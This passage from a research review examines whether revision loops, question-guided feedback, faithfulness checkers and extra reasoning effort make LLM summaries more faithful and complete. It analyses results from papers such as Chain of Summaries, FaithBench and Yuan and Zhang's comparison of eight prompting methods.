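This is suggestive, but no one looked for planted errors. GPT-4 also doesn't show the pattern. Its drafts under the combined prompt beat the one-step summaries by 34 wins to 26. Chain of Density, which runs in a single answer, has a similar problem because its prompt explicitly calls for a poor first version.

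The size of the advantage for separate calls is also uncertain. Separate calls produced summaries about 50% longer than the one-step summaries, while those from the combined prompt were only about 30% longer. The judge found that the longer summaries left out less (57 wins to 5 losses) but contained more irrelevant material (19 wins to 42 losses). LLM judges tend to favour longer text, so length may explain some of the 77 wins. Two postgraduate students compared GPT-4's results for 30 of the pairs and preferred separate calls in 14 cases and the combined prompt in 8, a weaker preference in the same direction.

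### Giving the critic questions to check

A critic that only judges whether a summary is good can always suggest another improvement. More recent methods have the critic check whether the summary contains the answers to specific questions about the source.

*Chain of Summaries* (Brach, Koštáľ and Galke Poech, 2025) revises a summary in a loop. A model drafts a summary and writes a set of short questions and answers from the document. It then tries to answer the questions from the summary alone. Given the document, the summary and one or more of the questions it failed, it then updates the summary. After ten rounds, the program keeps the version that did best on a separate set of validation questions. The final test uses questions that were not used in the revision.

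These are scores on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with supporting documents. They range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the wording of the answers matches the correct answers.

| Text given to the model | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One-step summary | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Chain of Density | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
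| Chain of Summaries | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Revision guided by questions produced better results than the one-step summary for all three models, and even better results than the full document. Chain of Density did not improve on the one-step summary with GPT-4o mini and did worse with the smaller models. On SQuAD, another collection, GPT-4o mini scored 0.27 with or without repeated revision, but the full document scored only 0.28, so there was almost no room to improve.

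With Llama, ten rounds of one question each raised the score from 0.52 to 0.64 in a version that used human-written questions, while one round with up to fifty questions lowered it to 0.49. Part of the advantage of ten rounds may come from selection, because the program has ten versions to choose from instead of one. Brach and colleagues don't report scores for each round, so it's unclear when the gains ended. Their program chooses the best version for each document separately, which allows for later versions being worse.

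By the researchers' estimate, summarizing a document of 10,000 tokens this way takes about 133,000 tokens of reading and writing, roughly 13 times as much as a one-step summary. The loop also rewards adding facts but not working out how they connect. The revised summary of an article on Sherlock Holmes, for example, reads like a list of loose facts: Holmes's estimated year of birth, the films with Robert Downey Jr., the setting in Victorian London. Such a list is useful for answering trivia, and the researchers intended their summaries for other programs to consult.

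*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used questions to check a summary's coverage and faithfulness. For coverage, a model writes 6 to 12 questions about the source and tries to answer them from the summary. The questions it can't answer become the feedback. For faithfulness, it writes 4 to 10 questions and answers based on the summary, answers the same questions from the source, and compares the two sets of answers. If they differ too much, the feedback gives the correct answer from the source, so the writer doesn't have to search a long document for its own mistake.

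Average coverage across all summaries rose on each of the five collections tested. The largest gain was on patents, where the share of questions answerable from the summary rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Among patent summaries that started below 0.60, it rose from 0.43 to 0.79, a relative gain of 84%. Consistency changed much less. It rose from 0.82 to 0.88 on patents, hardly changed on Daily Mail articles, and fell from 0.78 to 0.73 on long scientific papers.

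The order of the steps may have contributed to the decline. The program prompts the writer to correct facts only once coverage is high enough, and average coverage on the scientific papers was still only 0.59 after revision. For many of those summaries, the program may therefore have requested additions but never corrections. Nguyen and colleagues recommend dealing with consistency first.

Their coverage gains are hard to interpret because the same model wrote the feedback and computed the scores. That model ran with almost no randomness, so its scoring questions probably covered the same points it had already listed for the writer to include. When Brach and colleagues gave Qwen up to fifty questions in one round, its score on those questions rose from 0.23 to 0.53, but its score on unseen questions fell from 0.48 to 0.39. Human evaluators judged that 92% of the questions in *LongSumEval*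 were about key information, but that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many rounds their summaries went through.

Other recent systems include some protection against bad feedback. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) allows at most three rounds, to avoid drifting from the source, compressing too much or inventing content. If the summary still falls short on any criterion, the program returns the version whose lowest score is highest. *ReFeed* (2025) trains the rewriting model to reason about the feedback before acting on it, using critiques from both a weaker and a stronger model.

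### Why the gains stop

A simple calculation shows why repeated revision can help at first and then stop helping. Suppose a summary has 100 sentences, 10 of which the source doesn't support. The critic flags 60% of the unsupported sentences and 10% of the supported ones. Rewriting fixes 80% of the flagged unsupported sentences but introduces unsupported claims into 10% of the flagged supported ones.

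In the first round the critic flags 6 bad sentences, and rewriting repairs 4.8 of them. It also flags 9 of the 90 good sentences, and rewriting spoils 0.9. This leaves 10 − 4.8 + 0.9 = 6.1 bad sentences. In the next round there are fewer bad sentences to repair but more good ones to spoil, so the gain is smaller. Compare this with a poor critic that catches only 30% of the bad sentences and wrongly flags 30% of the good ones:

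| Round | Bad sentences, good critic | Bad sentences, poor critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 10.9 |
| Many | 2.0 | 11.1 |

The loop settles where each round spoils as many sentences as it repairs. If the critic catches a share c of the bad sentences and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, and rewriting repairs a share r of the flagged bad sentences and spoils a share s of the flagged good ones, the final number of bad sentences per 100 is

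100 · f·s / (c·r + f·s).

For the good critic, c·r is 0.48 and f·s is 0.01, which gives 2.04. For the poor critic, c·r is 0.24 and f·s is 0.03, which gives 11.1. The poor critic flags good and bad sentences at the same rate, so it does no better than chance. Any critic with equal c and f ends at 11.1, however many sentences it flags, because c and f cancel out.

The final number of bad sentences doesn't depend on the first draft, so revision can make a good draft worse. If only one sentence in 100 is bad at first, revising with the good critic raises the number to 1.5 after one round and eventually to 2.0. This could explain why revision slightly lowered the consistency of SummIt's best drafts, and why the gains in *LongSumEval* were much larger for weak summaries.

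Real loops are probably less effective than this. The calculation assumes that a bad sentence the critic misses in one round has the same chance of being caught in the next, but a model that misreads a passage will often misread it again. If the good critic always missed the same 40% of the original errors, four of the ten would survive any number of rounds. Revision can also add sentences, for example when the feedback is about coverage, and each new one may be wrong.

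### How reliable the critics are

Whether a loop helps therefore depends heavily on how well the critic tells supported sentences from unsupported ones. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on difficult cases. They took short passages that ten language models had summarised and kept the ones on which popular automatic checkers disagreed most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the subject, marked the unsupported parts of 660 summaries.

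The researchers scored the checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries a checker catches and the share of good ones it passes. Guessing scores 50%. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 57.65%, and HHEM-2.1-Open, a public version of Vectara's classifier, scored 51.37%. Both checkers are not much better than the poor critic in the calculation.

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose cases on which checkers disagreed, and checkers that disagree about a summary can't all be right. But GPT-4 Turbo and several other checkers that had no role in the selection also scored below 60%. The cases were hard for people too. In the first round, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose only after they discussed their differences. Much of the disagreement was over statements that go beyond the passage but are supported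 by common knowledge, or statements that only some annotators counted as errors.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, repeated the test on an extended version of FaithBench without these borderline cases. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents found by a search.) The best checker given no examples was o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 68.8% at its high setting. On a more ordinary set of summaries, GPT-4o reached 85.1%. A critic's usefulness thus depends on the kind of errors in the summary, and as the writing model improves, the remaining errors may increasingly resemble the hard cases.

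Tamber and colleagues then built a better checker, FaithJudge. Before it judges a summary, it reads other summaries of the same article, with the unsupported parts marked by people. With nine such examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. It caught 322 of 396 bad summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%). If the same rates held for single sentences, and rewriting worked as in the calculation, a loop with this critic would settle at about 2 bad sentences per 100. FaithJudge needs human-annotated summaries of every article, so it can compare models on a fixed set of texts but can't act as the critic for a new document.

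*LongSumEval*'s question-based checker doesn't need such annotations, but its reliability varied widely by document type. The rank correlation between its consistency scores and human ratings was 0.80 for patents, 0.46 for scientific papers and 0.12 for government reports, though the patent ratings covered only 30 documents. A revision loop that works for one kind of document may therefore fail on another.

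### Checkers that reason

A critic can also use extra computation by reasoning before it gives a verdict. Tamber and colleagues tested o3-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o, which is not one, with the same prompt and no examples. o3-mini did slightly better on FaithBench (68.8% against 65.9%) and slightly worse on average over four collections (75.0% against 76.6%). The models differ in much more than reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

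*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tests more directly whether reasoning helps models mark the exact words that a source doesn't support. It combines six human-annotated datasets into 6,461 examples, more than half of them summaries. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-4B did the task with reasoning on and off. For Olmo 3 7B, Huang and Lane compared two separately trained versions, one that reasons and one that doesn't. Reasoning improved the overall F1 score from 0.43 to 0.50 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.30 to 0.44 for Qwen and from 0.38 to 0.43 for Olmo.

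Precision is the share of the words the checker marked as errors that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' marked words that the checker found. The table shows both for summaries from FaithBench and from an older collection in which 91% of the summaries contain an error. Each cell gives the score without reasoning first, then the score with it.

| Model | FaithBench, precision | FaithBench, recall | Older summaries, precision | Older summaries, recall |
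|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.32 → 0.40 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.42 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.28 → 0.43 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.46 |

Reasoning mostly made the checkers more precise. Only Qwen, the smallest model, found many more of the unsupported words, and only on FaithBench. On the older summaries, recall fell for all three models. They may not have overlooked more errors, because a checker that marks only the wrong word in a phrase loses recall if the annotators marked the whole phrase.

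On a third set of summaries, Qwen's recall rose from 0.18 to 0.73 with reasoning, probably because it raised fewer false alarms rather than because it detected errors better. Most of these summaries contain no errors, and the scoring appears to give a checker full marks on an error-free summary if it flags nothing and zero if it flags anything. Without reasoning, Qwen often flagged text that was fine.

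The human labels are also noisy. Across all tasks, GPT-5 mini with reasoning found at least part of 75% of the passages that annotators marked. Huang and Lane used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to examine the passages GPT-5 mini missed entirely, and it attributed 64% of these misses to labeling mistakes. Most of the remaining misses were subtle, such as a claim slightly broader than the source allowed.

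Huang and Lane tested the checkers in isolation, not as critics in a revision loop, where fewer false alarms could matter a great deal. In the calculation above, cutting the good critic's false alarm rate from 10% to 5% lowers the final number of bad sentences from 2.0 to 1.0. Raising its catch rate from 60% to 80% instead lowers that number only to 1.5.

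## Eight reasoning methods and varying thinking budgets on eight summarisation datasets

In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) compared revision with seven other prompting methods for summarisation and with three reasoning models, all on the same 800 documents. They also varied how much a single model could think before it summarised, which separates the effect of computation from differences between models. They published the final version in July 2026 in the findings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

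### The methods and the documents

The baseline is a plain request to GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, for a concise, accurate summary that keeps the essential facts and adds nothing. All eight prompting methods also use GPT-4.1.

Four of the methods give the model extra material to work from. In cited summarisation, the model receives the source as a list of sentences and has to link each sentence of its summary to the source sentences that support it. In extract-then-abstract, it picks out the most important sentences, then writes the summary using both those sentences and the document. In the question-and-answer method, it writes questions about the document, answers them in separate calls, and uses the answers as notes. The chain-of-thought prompt lists what to look for, which for news is the people and places involved, the dates, the main events and how they turned out.

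Two of the eight methods make a plan before the final summary. Decomposition splits the document into chunks, summarises each chunk, and uses these short summaries as the plan. In planning, the model first writes a short outline covering the subject, purpose, style and important information.

The remaining two methods evaluate finished summaries. One is a refinement loop much like SummIt's. The other is self-consistency, in which the model writes several candidates and an LLM judge scores each against the document for faithfulness, coverage and fluency. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the summary.

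These methods use very different amounts of computation. Self-consistency with five candidates would take ten model calls, each including the document. The chain-of-thought prompt adds almost no computation, because it is an instruction to identify the people, dates and events "internally" and output only the summary. GPT-4.1 has no separate thinking stage, so it starts the summary immediately and gains no extra serial steps. This condition therefore tests the effect of a more detailed instruction. With the chain-of-thought prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), by contrast, the model first lists the three to five most important claims, with evidence for each.

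The three reasoning models are o1, o3 and GPT-5, all from OpenAI. They received the plain request and ran at medium effort.

Yuan and Zhang drew 100 documents at random from each of eight collections: news articles, chat conversations, Reddit posts, WikiHow instructions, scientific papers, groups of related news articles, chapters of novels, and tables from scientific papers. The chats average about 100 tokens and the scientific papers about 6,500, so even the longest documents are much shorter than the whole novels Hicke and colleagues used. Each document has a human-written reference summary.

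### Similarity to the references

The table gives averages over the eight datasets when the prompt contained no example summaries. ROUGE is the mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and all scores run from 0 to 100. Length is the summary's length as a share of the source's. The "without papers" column is recalculated from the published results for each dataset.

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | AlignScore | AlignScore without papers | Length |
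|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 19.2 | 85.2 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 29% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 17.5 | 84.9 | 60.9 | 68.5 | 38% |
| Cited summarisation | 19.0 | 86.1 | 62.2 | 69.4 | 26% |
| Extract-then-abstract | 19.7 | 86.1 | 61.7 | 68.9 | 23% |
| Question and answer | 18.7 | 85.2 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 42% |
| Decomposition | 17.4 | 85.1 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 35% |
| Planning | 16.8 | 84.9 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 40% |
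| Refinement loop | 19.8 | 85.7 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 32% |
| Self-consistency | 19.9 | 86.2 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 26% |
| o1 | 18.0 | 83.8 | 65.7 | 70.6 | 29% |
| o3 | 16.5 | 83.8 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 17.0 | 82.5 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 36% |

Self-consistency and the refinement loop scored highest on ROUGE, but they led the plain request by less than one point, and Yuan and Zhang ran each system only once per document. The chain-of-thought prompt, decomposition and planning scored lower than the plain request on both ROUGE and BERTScore. The question-and-answer method scored lower on ROUGE and about the same on BERTScore.

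Summary length probably explains part of the ranking. The references are short, so a long summary contains many words that they lack, which lowers its ROUGE precision. Across the twelve systems, length and ROUGE correlate at about −0.6. GPT-5's summaries of scientific papers are 11% as long as the source, while the reference abstracts are less than 3% as long.

Adding two example summaries to the prompt raised the plain request's ROUGE score from 19.2 to 21.6, level with the refinement loop and ahead of self-consistency at 21.0. The refinement loop still scored higher on BERTScore, at 86.3 against 85.0. The two examples raised ROUGE at least as much as any of the reasoning methods did, plausibly because they show the model how long the reference summaries are and how they are written, which has little to do with understanding the document.

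### The trade-off with faithfulness

Systems whose summaries were closer to the references tended to have lower consistency scores. Across the twelve systems, BERTScore and AlignScore correlate at −0.685 (p = 0.014). Yuan and Zhang conclude that prompting a model to reason improves the quality of its summaries but makes them less faithful, while built-in reasoning tends to make them more faithful but lower in quality.

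Twelve points is a small sample for such a conclusion, and nine of them come from the same model. Among those nine, the correlation is only about −0.3.

The scientific papers also account for most of the pattern. AlignScore ranges from 6.4 for self-consistency to 91.6 for GPT-5 on the papers, but every system scores between 66.7 and 70.6 on the other seven collections together. Leaving out the papers weakens the correlation across all twelve systems to about −0.3, which could easily be due to chance.

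These figures for single collections depend on a correction to the published results without examples, where eight of the twelve rows appear to list the collections alphabetically instead of in the order of the column headings. Reading those rows alphabetically puts every system close to 100 on the tables, which matches Yuan and Zhang's description. The mix-up doesn't change the averages over all eight collections, but it makes the separate averages for short and long documents unreliable. The chain-of-thought prompt's consistency scores are also identical with and without examples, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

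An AlignScore of 6.4 would normally mean that the source supports almost nothing in the summaries. Yuan and Zhang had two PhD students rate some of the summaries from 1 to 5, and their ratings for scientific papers look very different:

| System | AlignScore | SummaC | Faithfulness, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.5 | 45.5 | 4.15 |
| Self-consistency | 6.4 | 40.4 | 4.20 |
| Decomposition | 66.1 | 43.7 | 4.20 |
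| Extract-then-abstract | 12.1 | 45.7 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5 | 91.6 | 48.6 | 4.50 |

The students rated self-consistency slightly above the plain request, although its AlignScore was 77 points lower. Adding two examples to the plain request also lowered its AlignScore on the papers from 83.5 to 26.1, but lowered its SummaC score by only about two points. AlignScore seems to be affected by something other than unsupported claims on these documents. Shorter summaries mostly scored lower, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the chain-of-thought prompt produced longer summaries than the plain request and scored only 7.5.

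The claim that GPT-5 is the most faithful system is somewhat better supported, because it leads on several measures. Without examples, it barely beats the plain request, by 34.5 to 34.1 on SummaC and 72.9 to 72.2 on AlignScore. With two examples, its AlignScore lead is large (70.0 to 57.6), and about half of that lead remains when the papers are left out. Human raters also favoured GPT-5.

### Human raters and the LLM judge

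The students rated five systems on scientific papers, tables and WikiHow articles. The LLM judge, a GPT-based grader called G-Eval, used the same criteria.

| System | Faithfulness, judge | Faithfulness, people | Completeness, people | Conciseness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.97 | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Self-consistency | 4.99 | 4.27 | 3.72 | 4.20 |
| Decomposition | 4.98 | 4.22 | 3.83 | 3.77 |
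| Extract-then-abstract | 4.99 | 3.98 | 2.77 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5 | 4.96 | 4.42 | 4.48 | 3.17 |

The judge gave every system nearly full marks for faithfulness, so its scores can't be used to tell them apart. It ranked GPT-5 last of the five, while people ranked it first. This may also limit self-consistency, which uses a similar judge to choose among candidate summaries. If that judge also rates every candidate as faithful, it can only choose on coverage and fluency.

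People rated GPT-5's summaries the most complete and the least concise. The summaries were 26% to 62% longer than those from the plain request on the three collections, so some of the extra coverage may come from writing more rather than selecting content better. Averaged over the three criteria, GPT-5 and the plain request both scored 4.02, and self-consistency scored 4.06.

Yuan and Zhang don't state how many summaries the students read. The averages for single collections are all multiples of 0.05, which would fit ten summaries per system and collection. With samples of that size, the 0.2 gap in faithfulness between GPT-5 and the plain request is weak evidence at best. The gaps in completeness and conciseness are much larger and harder to dismiss.

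Other experiments give mixed results on whether elaborate prompts are worthwhile. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on summarising a medical consensus statement in at most 300 words, and found that the choice of prompting strategy made no significant difference. But *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) found that, for every model tested, a multi-step workflow for clinical summaries included more of the required facts than a single prompt did. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 48% to 65%. Yuan and Zhang's automatic scores could miss this kind of gain, because neither ROUGE nor a consistency score measures it directly.

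### A lost condition and a lost step

One of the WikiHow articles explains how to julienne vegetables, which means cutting them into thin sticks. It recommends a length of two to three inches for pieces that will be cooked and allows longer ones for pieces eaten raw. Near the end, it describes stacking the slices and cutting them into sticks between a sixteenth and an eighth of an inch thick.

The decomposition summary omits a condition on the length and gives two to three inches for all juliennes. The extract-then-abstract summary describes cutting the vegetable into rectangular chunks and keeping the juliennes uniform, but leaves out the final cut that turns the chunks into sticks. The summaries from the plain request and from GPT-5 include both the condition and the final cut.

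Yuan and Zhang attribute the first error to splitting the document and the second to extracting sentences from it. Splitting is probably only part of the explanation, because the condition and the length are in the same sentence, so a break between sentences can't separate them. More likely, the model dropped the condition while summarising a chunk and then relied on its own notes. In both methods, the final prompt still included the full article, so the model could have recovered what was missing. If it relied on its notes instead, intermediate notes can narrow a summary even when the source remains available. That would be a drawback of extra steps, though one article can't show how common it is.

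The reference summary has the same fault as the decomposed one. Its human author tells readers to cut chunks of two to three inches and doesn't mention raw vegetables. A score based on that reference would reward a model for omitting the condition.

### Varying the thinking budget

Yuan and Zhang also tested the effect of thinking effort alone, whereas the comparisons so far all change the prompt or the model. They gave GPT-5 the same request at effort settings from minimal to high, on WikiHow articles, scientific papers and tables. As effort rose, AlignScore fell, SummaC fell less steeply, and ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about the same. Yuan and Zhang interpret this as overthinking, in which the model elaborates on the source instead of compressing it.

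The scores don't fully support that interpretation. The human raters compared systems rather than effort levels, so nobody checked whether the high-effort summaries contained more unsupported claims. The result is more credible because SummaC fell as well as AlignScore, but SummaC might also fall if longer thinking led the model to combine more points correctly.

The second experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with thinking budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens:

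| Documents | Score | Budget 0 | Budget 256 | Budget 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | ROUGE | 23.7 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| News articles | SummaC | 32.2 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| News articles | AlignScore | 49.2 | 61.6 | 52.8 |
| Scientific papers | ROUGE | 22.8 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| Scientific papers | SummaC | 48.3 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Scientific papers | AlignScore | 87.8 | 97.6 | 74.7 |
| Tables | ROUGE | 17.4 | 17.7 | 17.2 |
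| Tables | SummaC | 30.7 | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Tables | AlignScore | 98.9 | 99.4 | 98.7 |

On the scientific papers, AlignScore rises from 88 to 98 at the middle budget and falls to 75 at the largest, while SummaC stays at 48 and then rises to 53. The largest budget therefore gave the least faithful summaries according to AlignScore but the most faithful according to SummaC. Both are supposed to measure faithfulness, so something else, such as the form of the summaries, must be affecting at least one of them. ROUGE also drops by three points at the largest budget, which suggests that the summaries changed in length or style. AlignScore's fall to 75 is weak evidence of overthinking because it matched the human ratings on these papers poorly. SummaC's rise isn't good evidence that thinking helped either, since the summaries may just have combined fewer points.

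AlignScore is highest at 256 tokens for all three kinds of document, which could mean that a little thinking helps and more doesn't. However, SummaC is highest at 256 tokens only for news, and only by half a point. With one run on each document, a difference that small is weak evidence.

The budgets also don't show how much the model thought. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 thinking tokens on a search task whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that the same model's visible thinking came to about 350 tokens at budgets of both 1,000 and 10,000, although Google's software reported an average of 1,687 at the larger budget. Raising the budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens may therefore have increased the thinking by much less than a factor of four. The experiment also can't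 show what several thousand tokens of thinking would do.

### GPT-5 at different levels of effort

In these results, GPT-5 is the most faithful of the twelve systems, but it becomes less faithful the more it thinks. These findings are compatible because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in its training and in many other ways besides reasoning. Together, though, they are evidence against the idea that built-in reasoning makes GPT-5 faithful. If thinking lowers its scores, GPT-5 would have scored even higher in the main comparison at minimal reasoning effort.

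On Vectara's leaderboard of summarisation errors, by contrast, more thinking seems to have helped GPT-5. The leaderboard uses HHEM to check summaries of a private set of articles. A copy of the older leaderboard kept by Ecosyste.ms lists an error rate of 4.9% for GPT-5 at minimal effort. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports 1.4% for GPT-5, still higher than o3-mini's 0.8%. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* attributes the 1.4% to high effort. If this secondhand attribution is right, more thinking cut GPT-5's error rate by about 70%.

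The two results come from different documents and different automatic checkers, and none of the checkers is reliable enough to settle the question. A better test would have people mark the unsupported claims in one model's summaries at several effort levels, and would report the length of the summaries.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, checked summaries of 1,800 conversations in more detail. They split each summary into single facts, had a model check these against the conversation, and measured what share of the conversation's key facts the summary covered. GPT-5's summaries covered 81.7% of the key facts and GPT-4.1's covered 60.1%. The conversation supported 96.4% of the facts in GPT-5's summaries and 95.2% of those in GPT-4.1's. The students' ratings also gave GPT-5 a much larger advantage in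 completeness than in faithfulness.

Zhou and colleagues also compared how long different reasoning models thought. Models that thought longer didn't tend to write better summaries. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, used the most thinking tokens, yet its summaries were middling or worse in faithfulness and conciseness. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.6 thought much longer than GPT-5, but their summaries covered less. These are different models, so the comparison can't show what would happen if one of them thought longer.

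It does show that the length of a model's thinking often matches the difficulty of the text poorly. DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Qwen3 model thought for about as long over short chats as over long meetings and screenplays, and GLM-4.6 thought longer over the simpler conversations. For such models, a higher budget may add computation to the summaries that need it least.

Most of the 2026 experiments that vary effort in newer models concern other tasks, and their results differ:

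- In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), the average share of GPT-5.5's references that could be verified rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, across 1,000 papers.
- In *MemoReason* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B answered questions about factual texts with 90.8% accuracy at low effort, 94.3% at medium and 92.7% at high. The fall at high effort was statistically significant.
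- In *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a simulated world, GPT-5.5's error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors in 7.2% of cases without thinking and in 7.7% to 8.1% with it.
- In *Much Ado about Prompting*, no single step from low to extra-high effort significantly improved GPT-5.4's labelling of text messages. With a minimal prompt, adding reasoning lowered its score by 11.5 percentage points on one task but raised it by 9.5 and 19.7 points on two others.

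*MemoReason* comes closest to summarisation because its questions depend on a given text. Its results show a gain followed by a smaller loss, which resembles the pattern in Gemini's AlignScores. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no matched comparison establishing that a method had improved a model's reasoning while making its answers less factual.

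## Reasoning models against their non-reasoning counterparts as summarisers

Another way to test whether reasoning helps is to give the same texts to a reasoning model and its closest non-reasoning counterpart. The best-known pair is DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They share a base model, but DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, code and language to train R1 to reason.

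The models in such a pair differ in two ways. R1 uses more computation on each summary than V3 does, and its extra training changed its parameters, which affect every word it writes. If R1's summaries are worse, the cause may be the thinking it does before answering, or the training may have changed its writing in ways that would appear even if it answered immediately. The comparison can only measure the two effects together. Turning thinking on and off within one model, as Yuan and Zhang did with Gemini, avoids this problem, but neither R1 nor OpenAI's o1 has an official setting for that.

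A combined measure is still useful for choosing between the two models, since the user gets both effects, but it can't show whether the extra computation helped.

### Chats, customer service and meetings

In *Reasoning or Not?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on summarising dialogues: R1 with V3, o1 with GPT-4o, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, both from Alibaba. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether o1 and GPT-4o share an architecture, so the researchers had to assume that the two are closely related.

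The dialogues came from four collections. SAMSum has short messenger chats, and DialogSum has everyday spoken conversations. CSDS has Chinese customer service dialogues, which the models summarised from the customer's side, from the agent's side and as a whole. QMSum has meeting transcripts that average about 9,000 tokens, and most of its summaries have to answer a specific question about the meeting.

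These are the ROUGE-1 scores, with each reasoning model to the left of its counterpart:

| Dialogues | o1 | GPT-4o | R1 | V3 | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 45.1 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 47.2 | 43.6 | 44.9 |
| DialogSum | 38.0 | 40.8 | 37.6 | 41.5 | 36.1 | 39.2 |
| CSDS, whole dialogue | 51.0 | 53.1 | 51.5 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 52.4 |
| QMSum, product meetings | 29.5 | 30.8 | 25.6 | 28.8 | 22.0 | 30.3 |

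The reasoning model scored lower in all twelve comparisons. The table shows only the product meetings for QMSum because the published figures for all meetings repeat those for committee meetings, probably by mistake. The reasoning models also scored lower on the committee and academic meetings. BERTScore mostly agreed with ROUGE, but its gaps were small, under one point for each pair on SAMSum.

The reasoning models were also much slower. R1 took 22 seconds per SAMSum summary and V3 took 3, while o1 took 5.5 seconds and GPT-4o took 1.3.

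The prompts may have favoured the non-reasoning models somewhat. For the three collections of shorter dialogues, the prompts included between 5 and 20 example summaries, and Jin and colleagues chose these numbers by testing GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. This can't fully explain the reasoning models' lower scores, because they also scored lower on QMSum, where the prompts had no examples.

### Distance from the human references

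A lower ROUGE score may only mean that a model writes differently from the person who wrote the reference, most obviously in length. Jin and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be wordier, and on the meetings QwQ-32B's summaries averaged 312 words, against 176 for Qwen2.5-32B's and 65 for the references. But in six of the twelve comparisons, the reasoning model scored lower even though its summaries were closer to the references in average length. This was true of all three pairs on CSDS, because the references there are longer than any model's summaries.

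Wording is a better explanation. In all twelve comparisons, the reasoning model's summaries had a larger share of words that did not appear in the dialogue. On the meetings, the share was 59% for R1, 45% for V3 and 27% for the references. People who summarise meetings evidently reuse many of the speakers' words, so a model that rewords more will match fewer words in the reference, even if it gets the facts right.

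One SAMSum chat shows how this can happen. Oli tells Katie about a car accident on Circle Drive and mentions trying to get to the Circle Mall. Pavel adds that the accident is on the news and that nobody died, and Katie is relieved. The 15-word reference summary reports the accident, its location near the mall and the lack of fatalities. V3's 14-word summary leaves out the mall. R1's 28-word summary includes it, but also reports who told whom and how Katie reacted. R1's summary contains nine of the reference's 15 words and V3's contains seven, but V3 scores higher on ROUGE-1, about 0.48 to 0.42, because its summary is half as long.

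Jin and colleagues present this chat as an example of reasoning leading to wordiness and possible errors. The wordiness is clear, but it is more extreme here than usual, since R1's SAMSum summaries average 30 words and V3's 28. The error is doubtful, because the researchers highlight R1's mention of an attempt to reach the mall, in its chain of thought, as a possible hallucination, but Oli reports that attempt in the chat.

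They also report BARTScore, computed without the references. It uses a language model to estimate how probable the summary is given the dialogue. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. o1 is level with GPT-4o on DialogSum (−2.05 against −2.06) and CSDS (−4.12 against −4.11), and slightly behind on SAMSum. R1 is clearly behind V3 on both English collections, with −2.40 against −2.03 on SAMSum and −2.40 against −1.92 on DialogSum. QwQ-32B also trails its counterpart.

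Much of o1's gap in ROUGE may only reflect how much its summaries differ from the references. For R1 and QwQ-32B, some gap seems to remain when summaries are scored without references. This is weak evidence that their summaries are worse, because copying the dialogue's wording also makes a summary more probable given the dialogue, and R1 copies less.

### Rankings by other models

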